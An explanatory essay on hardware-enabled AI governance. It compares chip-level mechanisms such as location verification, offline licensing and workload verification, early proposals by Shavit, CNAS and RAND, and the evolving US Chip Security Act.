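# Does hardware-enabled AI governance serve safety or geopolitical control?

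## What chip-level governance is and the two purposes it is offered for

Hardware-enabled AI governance is the use of features in AI chips, or in their associated firmware and software, to verify or limit where the chips are and what they do. AI chips here are data-centre processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that companies use to train and run large AI models. Researchers and officials propose such features for two purposes. The safety purpose is to enforce limits on dangerous AI training, up to and including a pause. The geopolitical purpose is to keep advanced chips away from rival states to preserve one state's lead. A single feature can often serve both purposes, at least in principle, so people who disagree about the aims of AI policy sometimes support the same feature.

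### Why rules attach to chips

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power (compute). Data, algorithms and a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished model, are all information. Anyone with a copy can easily make another, and governments have no practical way to recall the copies. Chips are physical objects, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists four related properties of compute. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold the hardware from particular buyers. Regulators can count computation, usually in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up a training run. Finally, very few firms make the chips.

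The other three properties would be much harder to use without that last one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report from a workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, points to Nvidia for chip design, TSMC for fabrication and ASML for manufacturing equipment, with most of the supply chain in countries allied with the United States. It also cites an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule could cover them without affecting phones and cars. Buying is also concentrated, with only a handful of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models of their time) running clusters on the scale of 100,000 H100s.

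Lawmakers already use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025. Both thresholds depended on developers' own figures. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the arrangements in the EU, the United States and Britain and found that none included an independent technical means of checking the figures.

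Export controls, the national rules that forbid or license sales to foreign buyers, have a similar gap because they depend on someone being able to tell where a chip goes after the sale. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A check inside the chip would, in principle, help with both gaps.

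Chip-level governance assumes that compute is a decent proxy for danger, but the proxy is getting worse because a given level of capability takes less compute each year. Ansari describes how a developer could get round a threshold by training a large "teacher" model above the limit, never releasing it, and using it to produce a marketable model below the limit. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes under 1% of the compute of the original run. Startups have also trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. These models are small by frontier standards, but they undermine the idea that serious training must happen in one visible building. Sastry and colleagues concede that compute rules would miss specialised models that are dangerous but take little compute to train. The argument for governing chips therefore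 applies to the largest training runs, and it holds for as long as the worst risks first appear there.

### Five families of mechanism

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in an AI chip, or in the firmware or software tied to it, that verifies or limits where the chip is or how someone uses it. O'Gara and colleagues also include features in network cards and switches, and they note that a mechanism need not require new silicon. A firmware update may be enough if the chip already has the right security features. Similar mechanisms are common in consumer electronics. The iPhone uses one to block unauthorised applications, and many video games use one to catch cheats. CNAS also cites a worse precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which was supposed to be a security device but had a built-in back door that gave officials access to private data.

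Most of the designs rely on attestation. The chip holds a private cryptographic key and uses it to sign a statement about its identity, its configuration or the work it has done. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner or exporter says it is, usually by timing the chip's signed reply to servers at known locations. It can confirm that a chip is outside China without giving an address or revealing what the chip is computing. This limited disclosure is a selling point for exporters, but someone worried about a dangerous training run mainly needs to know what the chip is computing.

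Under offline licensing, a chip works fully only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, which must be renewed periodically. Each licence allows a set amount of computation, which a meter on the chip counts down. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows drastically or stops until the owner obtains a new licence. The circuitry can be small. Ansari describes one design that scatters security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each across the chip. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or half a percent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that the blocks could stay so small once engineers add defences against voltage glitches and against attackers who read secrets from the chip's power use.

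Workload verification, a check of what computation a chip has performed, has several levels. The simplest is metering, in which the chip signs a count of its own operations. The next is classification, in which software infers from power draw, network traffic and similar signals whether a cluster is training an AI model. Classifiers have reached 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when users cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested them against people who disguise their work. The most detailed level would let a developer prove that it left certain data out of training, or ran a particular safety test, without showing anyone the model. This would require a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter.

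Limits on networking rely on the fact that frontier training currently needs very fast links among thousands of chips. In one version, the manufacturer fixes a set of chips into a pod, with fast links inside it and slow ones to everything outside. In another, each chip checks the cryptographic identity of its neighbours and connects to no more than a permitted number, which a regulator can raise or lower. Either way, the chips remain useful for smaller jobs. But an evader need not break every chip. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged training updates between pods, and better methods of decentralised training would make even slow links sufficient.

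Remote disabling means that an authority degrades a chip or turns it off after the sale, for instance because the chip has turned up in the wrong country. In the designs that Ansari surveys, the authority mostly does this by withholding the next licence, so the chip degrades or shuts off when its current licence expires, without a kill command. This mechanism is close to offline licensing, and I would not draw a sharp distinction between the two. One difference is that a licence can set terms for every owner in advance, while disabling is a decision against a particular owner.

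### What exists and what is still research

Ansari sorts twenty mechanisms into four tiers. "Currently deployable" means working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering work but no new fundamental research, "requires R&D" mechanisms are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear route to a product. Several mechanisms fall into two tiers, depending on how strong an attacker they must withstand.

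| Family | Nearest thing in commercial use | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Near-term in software; requires R&D for tamper-resistant hardware |
| Offline licensing | Intel On Demand, which gates chip features | Near-term on existing security features; requires R&D to withstand a state |
| Workload verification and metering | Cloud usage records; performance counters on the H100 | Classification deployable with cooperative users; on-chip metering requires R&D |
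| Limits on networking | Nvidia's A800 and H800, with slower links | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it |
| Remote disabling | Licences that let a firm deactivate certain features | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |

The middle column makes the technology look somewhat better than it is. The H100's counters exist for debugging, and firmware can access them, so they would be weak evidence against a dishonest owner. For the A800 and H800, which were export versions, Nvidia cut the speed of chip-to-chip links from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). That did not cap the number of chips in a cluster, and the Chinese company DeepSeek still used the H800 for its language model.

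The ratings come from published literature, not hardware tests, and take the more cautious view where sources disagreed. At least one is now out of date. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's location tool now covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and that the company will require non-American "neoclouds", firms that rent out AI computing power, to use it.

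Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most (metering, proof of training and hardware off-switches) are among the least mature. One estimate in the taxonomy is 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for wide deployment. Chipmaking may become less concentrated in that time, and mandating these features depends on that concentration. Location checks, which have the most direct use in export control, are the closest to ready. If governments adopt whichever mechanisms work first, they will have a tool for geopolitical control years before they have one for safety.

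Every family must also work while the party it restrains holds the chip. A company that wants to evade a rule will mostly attack the firmware, which existing defences can in principle handle. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but only one chip at a time, so doing this to thousands makes little economic sense. Ansari regards a back door planted during design or manufacture as the more serious threat from states. The taxonomy recommends tamper evidence as the standard, as in nuclear inspections, so that an attack leaves traces someone can find later. This suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it is much less useful for smuggled chips kept where inspectors will never go.

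### The two purposes

The safety purpose rests on the harm that very capable models might do in anyone's hands. O'Gara and colleagues list help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, military uses that raise the risk of war, and loss of human control over AI systems. If training above some size is too dangerous, a limit has to apply to every developer that could exceed it, wherever they are. Developers also need to be able to verify each other's compliance, because one that suspects its competitors of cheating has a motive to cheat too, and all of them may race ahead for fear of falling behind. Chips that could prove compliance would weaken that motive for companies as well as states.

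The geopolitical purpose concerns which countries hold the capability. The Congressional Research Service describes the stated aims of American policy as sustaining the US lead in advanced chips and AI while slowing China's development of competitive capabilities. McGuire (2025), in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called advanced chips the United States' largest single advantage over China in AI and said the best American chips had five times the performance of China's best. There is also a serious security argument for this purpose. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, China seeks military uses for commercial technology, so a government that expects to face the resulting weapons has reason not to supply the chips, even if nobody ever loses control of an AI system.

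The two purposes can overlap. If fewer parties hold powerful AI, fewer can misuse it and fewer must agree before anyone can slow down. A leader with a comfortable margin can also pause for safety tests without being overtaken. Somebody committed only to safety might therefore favour export controls. But the margin lowers risk only if the leader uses it to be cautious, and a ban on sales abroad does nothing to make the leader cautious. Limiting who holds powerful AI also means that somebody chooses the holders. Sastry and colleagues write that control over compute can influence which AI systems are built, when, and "by whom", and they count the concentration of power among the risks.

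The two purposes call for different restrictions. A safety limit treats training runs of the same size alike, whether they are in Texas or Shanghai, while an export control tries to prevent only the one in Shanghai. An export control may also keep a Chinese hospital from buying chips for work that no safety rule would restrict, since today's controls, as CNAS complains, apply regardless of end use.

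O'Gara and colleagues suggest that if hardware let regulators reliably see what chips were doing, regulators would have less need to keep those chips out of rival countries. They acknowledge that the confidence required might be extremely high. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that administers export controls, showed some interest in this idea in October 2023. It asked for hardware features that would limit the training of large dual-use models, meaning models with both civilian and military uses, and raised the possibility of exempting chips with those features from export controls. Such features serve the safety purpose, although the proposed exemption concerned only exports.

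### The American controls since October 2022

A body of US export law already serves the geopolitical purpose. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, which CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* describes as the most expansive export-control action in decades. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800. BIS brought those under control in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed the weaker H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system with three tiers of countries, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce it. BIS then loosened some controls. It approved H20 sales to China in August 2025, on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds, and its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*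 (2026) moved the stronger H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a stricter rule, in force since 19 November 2026, that covers chips for data centres anywhere in the world if they provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, and formally removes most of the Diffusion Rule. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

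### Five questions to ask of any scheme

Sponsors can describe almost any of these mechanisms as serving either purpose, so their descriptions are weak evidence of what a scheme would do. The scheme's design is better evidence, and five questions help identify the parts that matter.

- Whose chips does it cover? A scheme that reaches only exported chips cannot limit a training run at home.
- What does it measure or block? A chip's location matters to an exporter, while a limit on training needs some account of the computation.
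- Who holds the keys and the data? It might be one government, the manufacturer, or several states together, as in FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposed open design for rules that several states agree.
- Who can check the design? A foreign buyer who cannot inspect it has no good way to rule out a hidden back door.
- What triggers enforcement? A training run above an agreed number of FLOP is something any developer could be guilty of, whereas a chip's arrival in a forbidden country is an offence only for those on the wrong side of the border.

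## The first detailed proposals, 2023 and 2024

Three early texts shaped much of the later discussion of chip governance. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how rival states could check each other's training runs. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024, started from American national security and the weaknesses of export controls. The same month, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, published a working paper on features that might exempt a chip from those controls. All three connect safety with geopolitics, but they rely on the safety argument to very different degrees.

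### How rival states could check a training run

Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published his paper five months after the first American chip controls. He used those controls to illustrate the problem that useful and dangerous training runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data, so a government that cannot tell them apart may deny access to the chips altogether. Shavit suggested that if the American and Chinese governments could agree on permitted uses and verify that Chinese companies kept to them, the United States might be able to avoid further restrictions or reverse existing ones.

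Shavit modeled his proposal on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects states to verify that they keep their commitments. Shavit assumed that an opponent would cheat only if it could still appear compliant, so he designed his system to expose forbidden training runs and left punishment to governments.

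Shavit proposes taking the evidence from the chip's memory. A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so developers split them into shards and spread these across the cluster. Each chip updates its shard after every training step. Firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy its shard to storage that the developer controls. It would also compute a hash of the shard, a short fingerprint that in practice only that exact data will produce, and store it where the developer cannot alter it. The inspector would collect the hash, while the weights would stay with the developer.

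The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was coming could swap in fake weights. Chipmakers would also have to sign only firmware that includes the logging, and the chips would have to reject anything unsigned. Nvidia had already used a similar method to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards.

A fingerprint of one shard shows little by itself, so for each one the inspector finds, the developer must produce a training transcript. This contains the settings, the random starting point, the training data in order and copies of the whole model saved during training (checkpoints). Repeating the training from the transcript should give almost the same weights, so a transcript that leads to the logged shard is evidence of what the chip was doing.

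Repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Inspectors would instead choose a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrain from the earlier checkpoint in each pair and check whether the result is close to the later one. They would have to allow a small tolerance because hardware noise makes an exact match unlikely. The retraining would happen on a "trusted cluster", a set of offline machines that both sides trust, so the developer could supply the real data without showing it to the inspectors. Once the transcript passed, the inspectors could test it against whatever rule the parties had agreed. The rule might limit total FLOP, forbid training on code for cyberattacks, or cap the model's score on a benchmark.

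This is the least finished part of the scheme. Shavit adapted it from "proof of learning", a method for proving who trained a model, and other researchers had already found ways to fool the original version. His problem is harder because a cheating developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more on faking another than the training cost. One defence is to have the chip record a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when the developer cannot yet know which weights a snapshot will capture. Shavit could not see how to extend this to forms of reinforcement learning in which the data are generated only during the run. This limitation matters more now that reinforcement learning is a large part of frontier training.

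### How many chips inspectors would have to examine

Shavit proposes inspecting chips in person rather than relying on their remote reports, because an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security. Most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would match each serial number, read the log and look for tampering.

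They need to find only one chip from the forbidden run. If a share q of the owner's chips holds evidence, the chance that s random picks all miss it is (1 − q)^s. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q), where q = H/(aTC) × (1 − e^(−fT)).

Here, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP a chip can do in a day, C is the number of chips the owner has, and f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day. In this simplest case, T is both the length of the run in days and the time between rounds of inspection. The first part of q is the share of the owner's chips that the run needs. The second part is the chance that a given one of those chips has logged at least one snapshot.

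Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100s and spends 30 days on a forbidden run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. The run occupies roughly 3,800 chips. With a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold evidence, so inspectors need to examine a little over 60 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one. Shavit gives the yearly totals for runs of several sizes:

| Size of the run | Inspections a year, owner with 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, owner with 10 million H100s |
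|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP (GPT-3) | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

Bigger runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. Strictly, the guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the limit, since a snapshot from before the developer crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation. Inspectors who want to stop a run before it reaches the limit can set a threshold at a fraction of the limit and sample continuously. A pause would need something like this, because once the weights exist, anyone who has them can copy them undetectably.

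Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide monitoring would need. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold. Detecting that run would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. I would treat this only as an argument that the inspectorate could be about as large as an existing one, since the number of inspectors rises as the world's stock of chips grows.

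Sampling works only if inspectors know which chips exist. Shavit therefore wants an international consortium to monitor the factories that can make chips at the required level and to follow each chip to its final owner. There were fewer than two dozen such factories in 2023. The consortium would keep a directory of owners and update it when chips change hands or break. He describes this as a natural extension of the tracking that already supports US export controls. A registry built to catch smugglers could become part of a treaty's inspection system if the other parties could trust its contents.

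Shavit acknowledges two large gaps in the scheme. First, hundreds of thousands of data-centre chips had already been sold by 2023, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to find them. Second, AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and there is no straightforward way to detect from firmware which job is running. Until someone solves that problem, owners would have to exempt some of their chips from logging. Inspectors could then vouch only for the remaining chips, and anyone planning a forbidden run would use the exempt ones.

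Shavit calls the framework "fundamentally non-coercive", because it needs the continuous consent of the party under inspection. He compares it to the START treaties, under which Russia let Americans inspect its missiles in exchange for certainty about American ones. He also wants open designs for the part of the chip that its security depends on, so that a state that does not trust the manufacturer can look for back doors. Later treaty drafts also addressed the problem of mutual verification.

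### CNAS's security module and operating licences

CNAS begins with the misuse of AI for mass surveillance, cyberattacks and new biological weapons, which it treats as risks to US national security. It then moves quickly to export controls, which it calls "lackluster as a stand-alone solution". Controls have to be broad to work, but broad controls hurt American firms, alienate partner countries and encourage foreign buyers to build supply chains without American parts. Export controls are also hard to enforce against smugglers. CNAS hoped that controls built into chips would let the government restrict particular users and uses while allowing freer sales to everyone else.

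The design centres on a security module, a hardened component on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module checks that the chip has valid, current firmware and software and, where the rules require one, a current operating licence. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip. Owners would therefore have to install fixes for known security flaws to keep using their chips. A government could use the same update channel to apply a new export rule to chips it had already allowed abroad.

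The operating licence is a form of offline licensing in which the manufacturer or a regulator issues each chip its own key. CNAS describes withholding the key from owners who obtained the chip in violation of export controls or who refuse a legally required check on what the chip is doing. Whoever controls the licence's renewal could therefore use the same key to enforce a sales ban or a training limit.

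CNAS proposes to make those checks through trusted execution environments (TEEs), which it presents as an alternative to secret monitoring and back doors. But the other side can rely on the evidence from a TEE only as far as it has reason to trust the hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a later analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, finds the case for TEEs compelling but considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. A Chinese laboratory asked to rely on an American chip would want to inspect the chip itself, as well as the signed statements it produces.

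CNAS advises policymakers to cover the specialised data-centre chips that export controls already target. It would mostly leave consumer graphics cards alone, although it allows for some limited mechanisms if those cards come under control later. Export controls define chips by product type, and American companies buy the same products for use at home, so the module would be in their data centres too. The restrictions, however, would start with foreign buyers. CNAS's first step is a firmware update for exported chips, tied to the terms of the export licence, especially for places where buyers are likely to divert them. If a government later wanted to limit training by its own companies, it would need to make a political decision but might not need new chips.

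CNAS applied the same staged approach to security. It distinguished between minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings, and wanted chips to be proven in easier settings before anyone relied on them in harder ones. Early firmware would add some protection to exports that the government already planned to approve. Tamper-evident chips would come next, for places that inspectors can visit occasionally, and tamper-proof chips would reduce the need for visits. CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take 18 months to four years to develop. It also wanted public prizes for finding flaws in existing chips, which seems sensible given how much would depend on that estimate.

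### Access to foreign markets as the reward

Chipmakers have little reason to spend years on a feature that can switch off their products. As an incentive, CNAS proposed an "advance export market commitment", in which the Commerce Department would specify security features and promise better access to foreign markets to firms that built them. The department might promise not to extend controls to new countries, or it might relax its presumption of denial for lower-risk customers in China. This would cost the Treasury nothing, because the government would be allowing sales that its own rules would otherwise block. In a follow-up that December, CNAS (2024) again recommended conditional export licensing, which would exempt hardware with the right features from new restrictions.

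*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, is about this bargain. Its subtitle refers to technical solutions for exempting items that would otherwise fall under export classifications 3A090, which covers advanced chips, and 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies that contain them. An item's classification determines whether the seller needs a licence, so an exemption could open a market without a separate negotiation over every shipment. The paper followed BIS's request of October 2023, which had raised the same possibility.

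RAND examined two mechanisms, offline licensing and the pod design described earlier, which it called a "fixed set". A fixed set allows fast links only within a predetermined group of chips. It is closer to a safety limit than a location check is, because it restricts the scale of computation wherever the chips are.

But the exemption rewards manufacturers only for adding the feature to exported chips. A chip sold in Texas needs no export licence, so the exemption gives its manufacturer no reason to limit what an American buyer can do with it. A company might still put the mechanism in every chip to keep one production line, and switch it on only for foreign customers. Export access could therefore plausibly pay for the engineering, but it does little to get the limits applied in the United States. The reward also depends on export controls remaining in force. If the government approves exports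 of an unmodified chip, the manufacturer no longer needs the mechanism to sell it abroad.

RAND also held a workshop at which people from industry, civil society and government assessed four options and preferred narrow designs. A mechanism that does one thing gives an attacker less to exploit and a buyer less reason to fear that the seller will find new uses for it. CNAS had proposed the opposite, a general platform whose rules could change after sale. The choice affects both safety and geopolitical control. A narrow location check might be easier to sell and secure, but nobody could later turn it into a limit on training. A general platform could serve a future safety agreement, but because its rules can change, its owner has to trust whoever controls the updates.

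Interest in cheaper and faster versions followed. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design*, a technical report from April 2024, described a minimal form of offline licensing that a firmware update might add to suitably equipped existing chips within a year. The mechanism fits both the title, which is about export controls, and the abstract's opening sentence, which is about preventing unregulated training of potentially dangerous frontier models.

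### What the safety arguments support

The safety argument in Shavit's paper determines nearly all of the design. He worries that rivals who would all prefer more testing will cut corners because they cannot see whether the others are being careful. His scheme therefore records training, applies to companies and governments alike, and gives each side a way to reassure the other. Without the safety argument, there would be little reason to collect snapshots of weights.

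The case for the security module in CNAS's report would stand without much of the safety argument, because smuggling, lost sales and national security would be enough to justify it. The report lists international agreements on training among the "later applications", after export enforcement. The safety argument could still be sincere, since CNAS wanted the features in place before the risks became acute and observed that governments need not use them immediately. But the report explains how to get the hardware built in much more detail than how a state would come to accept limits on its own developers.

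RAND's approach falls between the two. The fixed set addresses the scale of training, which is a safety concern, but because of the exemption the limit applies only to foreign buyers. This sequence of proposals gives some support to critics who say that compute governance shifted its focus from misuse in general to China, although Shavit was already discussing Chinese access to chips in 2023.

The proposals also involve different kinds of international cooperation. Shavit wants states that distrust each other to share verification, with a consortium to monitor production and a chip directory they can all trust. CNAS wants the State and Commerce Departments to work with countries important to the supply chain, particularly Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and with "like-minded allies" such as Britain and the European Union. In its report, China appears mainly as a destination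 for controlled chips and an especially difficult place to secure them. CNAS suggests that the hardware could support future international agreements, but does not explain how a rival would gain enough control over the system to trust it. RAND's exemption needs no foreign agreement, since the US government would decide which features qualified.

### Heim's reservations

In 2024, Lennart Heim, a compute-governance researcher and co-author of the RAND paper, published his concern that people might choose a hardware solution before deciding what problem it should solve, or whether a simpler measure would do. He did not oppose the mechanisms in principle. If a developer rents its chips from a cloud company, for instance, a government can place duties on the company without changing the chips. The case for hardware is stronger when the chips are in a country whose companies the government cannot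 regulate, but the owner then also has the most freedom to attack the chips.

Heim also stressed that hardware features would take time to have much effect. A feature in a new generation of chips does nothing about older ones, and years may pass before the new generation makes up most of the world's computing power. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability. These problems weaken both export controls and safety limits, but safety limits more. An export control can do some good by making a rival's access to chips slower and more expensive, even if some chips get through, but a limit meant to prevent a dangerous model fails if one developer trains it on chips the rule does not cover.

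## The Chip Security Act: a US bill to track exported chips

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a way to check whether AI chips sold abroad have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. CNAS had recommended starting with security features on exported chips, and the bill would make something like that compulsory. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, as co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate version. Over the next year the drafters gave Commerce more time and gave chipmakers more ways to comply. In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package.

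### The smuggling it is meant to stop

Nobody knows how many AI chips reach China illegally. In June 2025, a month after Huizenga introduced the bill, CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. That median is more than the roughly 100,000 H100s in a leading developer's cluster, although there is no reason to think that one Chinese buyer got them all. The case for the bill depends a good deal on the true number. Ordinary enforcement might contain the smuggling of 10,000 chips spread over many buyers, but several hundred thousand in one year would suggest that the controls were failing at their main purpose.

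The bill's drafters gave no figure for the scale of illegal chip diversion. A draft substitute from July 2025, also titled *Chip Security Act* (2025), added a finding that diversion, particularly to China, was "a significant and growing issue". The finding states the sponsors' view without adding evidence. In its official cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office predicted that Commerce would deny more export licences under the new rules but that very few additional people or companies would face penalties. Diversion could be a significant problem and still lead to few penalties, because smugglers overseas may be hard to prosecute even if it is easy to notice that chips are missing.

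Tracking would produce better numbers, because Commerce could at least count a chip as missing if it stopped responding or an auditor could not find it. But the count would start with new sales and would include chips already abroad only when an owner openly resold them or shipped them on. The bill therefore does little about chips that smugglers have already delivered, so Heim's point about old hardware applies here too.

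### How the main duty changed

Huizenga's original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), was short and fairly strict. Within 180 days of enactment, Commerce would have had to require every covered chip to be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. The bill defined chip security mechanisms very broadly, including any physical security mechanism and any that worked through software, firmware or hardware, but whatever the exporter chose had to verify location.

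The July 2025 draft doubled the time allowed to a year and changed "outfitted with" to "secured by". The new wording allowed methods that put nothing on the chip, and the draft listed several, including periodic inspections at the buyer's site. The March 2026 committee version kept this flexibility. The Congressional Budget Office said its mechanisms could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

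In June 2026 Huizenga proposed adding a longer version to the House defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) makes location verification one option among several. It requires the chip to have a mechanism that allows "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. These destinations are the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and any others that Commerce adds.

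| | May 2025, as introduced | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exporters must provide | Location verification on the chip | Location verification, with audits and company certifications among the methods | A reliable check for illegal diversion |
| Time allowed after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Compulsory for licence holders | Compulsory for licence holders | At Commerce's discretion |
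| Further mechanisms to study | Include workload verification and ways to modify smuggled chips | Neither named | Neither named |
| Adoption of useful further mechanisms | Commerce must require them | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | Not mentioned | Act does not direct Commerce to require them | Act does not direct Commerce to require them |

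The June amendment lists four ways to comply:

- The exporter can arrange regular audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- A company with its headquarters in the United States, or another body that Commerce considers reliable, can attest that all the chips are accounted for.
- The chip can answer a timed ping from a trusted server.
- Commerce can accept any other method, or combination of methods, that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

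"Attestation" in the second of these means a statement by a company, not one signed by a chip. A company that relies on its own attestation must certify that it keeps secure control of the chips throughout their operation, repair and disposal. An American cloud provider that runs its own data centre in Malaysia might therefore comply without changing its chips, but a Malaysian company that buys the same chips outright would probably need audits or pings.

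Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies, depending on the risk of diversion. This makes sense for catching smugglers, since checking every data centre equally would waste effort on those least likely to lose chips. The amendment also names American foreign policy as a ground for varying the rules, so the burden on a buyer would depend partly on that policy.

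### Which products the bill covers

All versions of the bill cover the existing export categories 3A090 and 4A090, from which RAND had considered exempting products with the right features. The June amendment adds related categories and products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar", so a manufacturer could not avoid the bill's requirements by making a chip with nearly the same performance under another classification.

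Other edits narrowed the coverage. Commerce would have to keep revising the definition to include only products designed or marketed for data centres. The definition would exclude consumer graphics cards, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. Excluding the network chips matters little for finding smuggled processors, but a regulator who wanted to limit training by restricting the links between processors would need them covered. O'Gara and colleagues had listed switches as one place where such a mechanism could sit.

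The amendment also exempts chip factories from the duty unless they design the chips they make. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors, but Nvidia would be responsible for any mechanism on them.

### Deadlines, reports and the register

Under the June amendment, Commerce would begin studying possible mechanisms on the day the bill became law. Within 210 days, it would have to report to Congress on what it planned to require, what this would cost and how it would introduce the requirements. It would have to propose rules within 270 days and issue the final rule within a year. Before then, it would have to consult chip companies, security and privacy experts, academics and other agencies. It would also have to work out how the rules could operate in countries whose privacy or data-localisation laws restrict what data can leave the country.

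The timetable is tight for a new technical standard. But the amendment limits the duty to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law and consistent with Commerce's recommendations. If Commerce concluded that pings were unreliable, it could begin with audits and company statements.

Reporting duties weakened over the same period. The original bill required a licensed exporter to tell Commerce promptly if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The June amendment only permits Commerce to include a reporting duty in the final rule. If it does, an exporter would have to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that the chip is still where it should be and the owner has had reasonable time to repair the fault. That could catch smuggling earlier, because the exporter would have to report without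 waiting for evidence of theft. It could also produce many false alarms from broken equipment, which is presumably why the drafters allowed time for repairs.

Every version of the bill lets the Commerce Department keep a register of exported chips. The department may verify the ownership and location of chips abroad, record each chip's current end user, and demand the information it needs to keep the register up to date. The original bill let it demand this information from licence holders. The June amendment extends the power to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. A violation would count as a breach of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export-control statute, and carry the same penalties.

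This register would be the part of the scheme most like Shavit's directory of chips and their owners. But it would belong to one government instead of an international consortium, and would cover only chips outside that government's territory. A treaty inspector might still find it useful, but could not use it to find out how many chips American developers hold.

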